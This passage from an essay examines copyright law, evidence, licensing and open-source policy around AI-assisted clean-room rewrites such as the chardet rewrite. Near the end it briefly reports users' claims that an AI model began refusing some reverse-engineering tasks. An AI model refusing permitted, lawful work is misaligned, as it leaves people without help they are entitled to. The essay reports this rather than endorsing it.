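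Ownership of an open-source library can be complicated because contributors usually keep the copyright in their code. Pilgrim wrote the first chardet by translating Mozilla's detector, so his copyright covers only what he added. The owner of an American work also has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing. An owner who registers after the copying began usually can't claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss.

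The owner may then have to say which parts of the program copyright protects. SAS lost an American case on this point in 2023 against World Programming, which it had also fought in Europe. World Programming gave the trial judge evidence that much of what SAS claimed was unprotected. SAS did not adequately identify which parts were still protected, so the judge dismissed the claim, and the Federal Circuit agreed. In *NEC v. Intel*, by contrast, Judge Gray required the accused company to prove that the hardware explained the similarities. A library's owner should still expect to point to particular passages or structures, which Fontana said nobody had done for chardet.

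Courts also differ on what happens after the owner has shown access and similarity. In the case against Michael Bolton, the Ninth Circuit said this creates a presumption of copying, which the defendant has to rebut by proving independent creation. Some other appeals courts ask the defendant only to produce evidence of independent creation, and the owner still has to persuade the jury. If nobody can find out what a model's training data contained, the missing evidence hurts the rewriter under the first rule and the owner under the second.

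The copyright owner does not have to prove that anyone intended to copy, as George Harrison's case showed. The Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that liability generally falls on whoever distributes the code, not on the company behind the model.

Several of the rewriter's answers don't depend on the model's training. The similar parts may be unprotected or trivial, as in *Altai*. The rewriter can also argue fair use, but has to prove it. A defence of independent creation is harder, because the rewriter has to account for what the model learned in training.

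### What only the model's developer knows

The company that trained the model can find out things that neither side can:

- Whether the training data included the original, and how many copies, forks and translations.
- What the model produces without the refusals and output filters that users encounter.
- The probabilities the model assigns to the original's text.
- The full reasoning traces, if users receive only summaries.

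Either side can ask for a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, but the judge can narrow a request that is too burdensome or would expose trade secrets. By then, the AI company may have retired the model or deleted its session records.

Training records are likely to matter most for obscure programs, since a model has probably trained on any famous library. For an obscure program, the records might show that the model never trained on the code, which would be strong evidence of independent creation.

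No court seems to have applied these rules to an AI rewrite yet. According to Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the chardet dispute had not reached the courts as of June. In November, Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) still only predicted lawsuits over cloned software.

A more recent dispute suggests what one might involve. Papermark makes open-source data room software, which companies use to share confidential documents. Open Source For You's *Corgi Denies Copying Code In Open Source Dispute* reports that Papermark accused Corgi, an insurance start-up, of reproducing its features and the wording of its interface. Corgi says it used none of Papermark's code. Papermark could easily show that Corgi had access to its code, which is public. Copyright does not protect features as such, but it might protect longer passages of interface text. To prove that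 Corgi copied the code itself, Papermark would probably need a court to order Corgi to produce its source code.

### Which records a rewriter should keep

Reed Smith tells companies to plan and document an AI clean room carefully and to assume it will receive extra scrutiny. The Software Freedom Conservancy gives more specific advice in its June 2026 *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. It asks contributors to record, in machine-readable form, which AI system and version they used and how it helped, and to archive their prompts and notes as if these were part of the source code. This advice is for free software contributors, but a defendant would need much the same records.

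| Record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, with all drafts and the monitor's changes | What the implementation team received | That the model knew nothing else about the original |
| Complete session logs and sandbox settings | What the agent read and which commands it ran | Whether remembered code influenced the result |
| Exact model version, or a hash of its weights | Which model an expert should test | What the training data contained |
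| Every run, including rejected ones | Whether the developer picked the least similar version | That any of the runs was independent |
| Similarity reports | How much of the original's code remains | How the new code came about, or whether it keeps protected structure |
| Extraction tests | That the model memorized a passage, if it reproduces one | That it memorized nothing, if the tests fail |
| Notes on what people wrote, chose or changed | Which parts of the new program have a human author | That those people had not seen the original |

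The records should give the exact model version because a company can update a model without changing its name. The developer should make them during the work, since a log is more convincing than a later recollection. Blanchard's log, for instance, showed an error in his first account.

Such records can also help the owner of the original code, because a log that shows an agent opening the old source is direct evidence of access. But deleting the log would be worse for the developer. If a developer destroys logs to keep them out of an expected lawsuit, an American judge can tell the jury to presume that the logs were unfavorable to the developer.

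### Can anyone license the new code?

A rewriter who wins the infringement case may still own little of the new program. FSFE explains that most countries recognize only people as authors, so nobody owns code that a model wrote entirely by itself. The US Copyright Office reaffirmed this view in January 2025. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which lower courts had refused copyright for a picture whose only named author was a machine.

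Detailed instructions usually don't make the user an author. FSFE compares prompting to the commission in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), where a non-profit gave a sculptor detailed instructions for a sculpture. Those instructions were only ideas, which the sculptor turned into a finished work. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, which FSFE takes as a sign that the user doesn't control the result. Moumoula and colleagues' repeated rewrites fit this argument well.

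People can still own what they contribute. The Copyright Office decided that copyright in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, covered its author's text and her arrangement of the text and pictures, but not the individual pictures. The FSFE thinks a programmer who designs a program's structure and uses a model only for support could similarly own that structure.

British and Irish law give copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements for creating it. No court has yet applied the British rule to a language model, according to FSFE, but the rule could protect a rewrite that nobody owns in the United States.

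If nobody owns the new code, its licence has little legal force. Blanchard moved chardet to 0BSD because of this doubt. A copyleft licence would lose the most, because it depends on the owner's right to stop people from distributing modified versions on other terms. The owner of the original code would keep any claim to protected code that appears in the rewrite.

A company that rewrites a library for a closed product may also be unable to use copyright against someone who copies its new code. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are responding by documenting their engineers' contributions and relying more on trade secrets.

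The advice to document human work can also conflict with the purpose of a clean room. A developer claiming copyright wants to show that a person made the creative decisions, but one claiming independence wants to show that whoever made them had not seen the original. Blanchard said he was "deeply involved in designing, reviewing, and iterating on every aspect of it". *AI can rewrite open source code* (2026) points out that this involvement could count against treating the new chardet as a wholly new project. Someone who had never seen the old code could be just as involved without this problem.

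### How open-source projects treat AI-written code

NetBSD, a free operating system, puts the burden of proof on contributors. Its *Commit Guidelines* presume that code from a language model is tainted, and forbid developers to add it without written approval from "core", the group that leads the project. NetBSD published the rule in May 2024, according to the mailing-list message *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*. The rule applies whether or not the model trained on anything resembling the contribution, and does not specify what evidence would satisfy core. A project can be this strict because it has no duty to accept anyone's code, whereas a court has to decide whether a particular program infringes.

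Gentoo, a Linux distribution, introduced its own restrictions at about the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*. In February 2026, members of Debian, another distribution, debated a resolution to allow AI-assisted contributions. Jonathan Dowland asked whether a model trained only on compatible free software would be acceptable if Debian treated all the model's output as a derivative work under the GPL. Someone replied in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) that they doubted Debian could simply decide what legally counts as a derivative work.

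Christian Kastner added that his own designs draw on all the code he has read, but nobody would call them derivative unless he copied a specific design. This is a good argument against the idea that all AI output is derivative of all the training data, but it doesn't apply to a model that has memorized a specific program and follows it.

The Software Freedom Conservancy has concluded that bans alone are no longer a good strategy. It supports projects that refuse AI-written code but asks them to be welcoming to people who submit it. It also advises against assuming that AI output escapes copyleft. Its safest option is to "Copyleft Everything", because every widely used model has trained on copyleft code and the courts have not settled the consequences. If a court later found GPL code in the output, a project that already used a compatible licence would have less to fix. Rewriting a library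 to replace its copyleft licence with a permissive one is the opposite approach.

The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, rejects the term "clean room" for such rewrites. Its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, told The Register that there is "nothing 'clean'" about a model that has ingested the code it is supposed to reimplement. Her objection, like Pilgrim's, is to the process rather than the finished code.

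### Would disclosure laws identify a repository?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

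Companies use the template to name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped material. For a large company, the list covers the top 10% of domains by volume. An owner could not learn from an entry for github.com which of the site's millions of repositories the company used. The name of a dataset could be more useful. The Stack, for example, has a tool that programmers can use to check whether the dataset includes their repositories. But a company may have filtered the dataset before training, so a match would not prove that it trained on their code.

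Since January 2026, a California law called AB 2013 has required a high-level summary of training data, but the summary does not have to list individual works. A separate bill, AB 412, would be more useful to copyright owners. The State Assembly passed it in 2025, and the Senate carried it over to 2026. Under the Assembly's version, the owner of a work registered with the Copyright Office could ask a company whether it had trained on that work, and the company would have to answer. An open-source project would have to register its code first, and the company might not recognize edited copies.

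The TRAIN Act, which US senators reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a company's training records if they believed in good faith that it had trained on their work. If the company did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work. This could help an owner prove access, but not substantial similarity.

In *FSF urges AI vendors to liberate LLMs*, the Free Software Foundation calls on AI developers to share "complete training inputs with every user". Code owners could then search those inputs for their code, and rewriters could check whether a model was trained on the original before using it.

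### Does cheap rewriting end copyleft?

Walled Culture argues that AI lets anyone move open-source code to any licence they like, and cites Bruce Perens in support. It predicts that the same technique will make copyright in commercial software pointless too.

Hatta argues that copyleft depended on rewriting being expensive. Replacing the Linux kernel or the GNU compilers would have taken skilled engineers years. AI has reduced the cost enough that a company can afford to replace small libraries, though the largest systems are still too complex. Hatta adds that even when a rewrite infringes, few maintainers can afford to sue a large company.

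Meeker agrees that copyleft is dying but thinks the decline began long before AI. She also doubts that rewriting a library just to avoid its licence is usually worthwhile. The result is in effect a fork that somebody has to maintain and users have to trust, which she says nearly always costs more than complying with the original licence. AI may reduce that cost too, since Claude has done much of chardet's later maintenance.

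Others point out that free software itself began with a rewrite. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* describes the GNU project, which Richard Stallman announced in 1983, as a clean-room version of Unix. It also quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who expects AI to make volunteers' few weekend hours ten times as productive. In *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) welcomes easy reimplementation and says he had wanted a version of chardet without the GPL.

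Free software advocates can also use these tools. Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, writes that more people are using AI to gain control of devices that manufacturers had locked. *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies* warns that if free projects refuse AI, companies will be able to clone free programs cheaply, while free replacements for proprietary programs will remain expensive to maintain.

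The history of GNU is good evidence that reimplementation can be lawful and can benefit free software. But a lawful rewrite can still weaken copyleft, and GNU's history is not evidence against Hatta's point about effort, because GNU's programmers had to spend years on their work.

The benefits are also uneven. An agent can study an open-source program's code, which its model may have memorized, but it usually has to recreate a closed program from documentation and behavior. The chardet rewrite was usable within days, while the Adobe replacements were not.

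AI companies could widen this difference by restricting reverse engineering. Walled Culture cites users' reports that Claude Opus 5.5 began refusing some reverse-engineering tasks at the end of October 2026. Such restrictions would mainly protect closed programs, because nobody has to reverse engineer a program whose source is public.

### Proposed remedies

One response is to put conditions on training. The terms of the calendar program Remind forbid AI developers from training on its code unless they release all of the model's output under the GPL. In *Is it free software?*, Fontana, posting as rfontana (2026), questioned whether the program would still be free software with that restriction. Remind's author, dskoll (2026), replied in the same discussion that the aim was to express disapproval of "copyleft washing". The condition may have little effect. If training is fair use, a company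 doesn't need the copyright owner's permission, so it may not have to accept the owner's terms.

Ronacher suggests relying on trademarks instead. A trademark could stop someone from releasing a rewrite under the old project's name, which was a large part of the complaint about chardet, but not from releasing the same code under another name. Weinberg (2026) recommends learning from open-source hardware, whose designers have long shared their work without full intellectual property protection.

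Hatta's own proposal is for developers to make AI models reproducible, so that anyone with the declared code, data and settings could recreate the weights. Free software projects already do this with ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program.

This would be much better for a clean room than a published list of training data. If an outsider retrained the model from the declared data and got identical weights, the developer would be very unlikely to have left anything out of the list. A search of the data could then show whether the model had trained on the original or a recognizable copy. Hatta also points to work on making models give the same output every time. With a model like that, an expert could repeat the rewriting session and check the log against the result.

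Exactly reproducing a model is difficult because training involves random choices, and graphics processors can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Hatta cites researchers who overcame these problems for seven deep-learning models. Reproducing a large language model would mean paying for the whole training run again, and the developer would first have to release all its training data. Even then, reproducibility would only establish what the model was trained on, and would not stop anyone from using it to replace a copyleft library.
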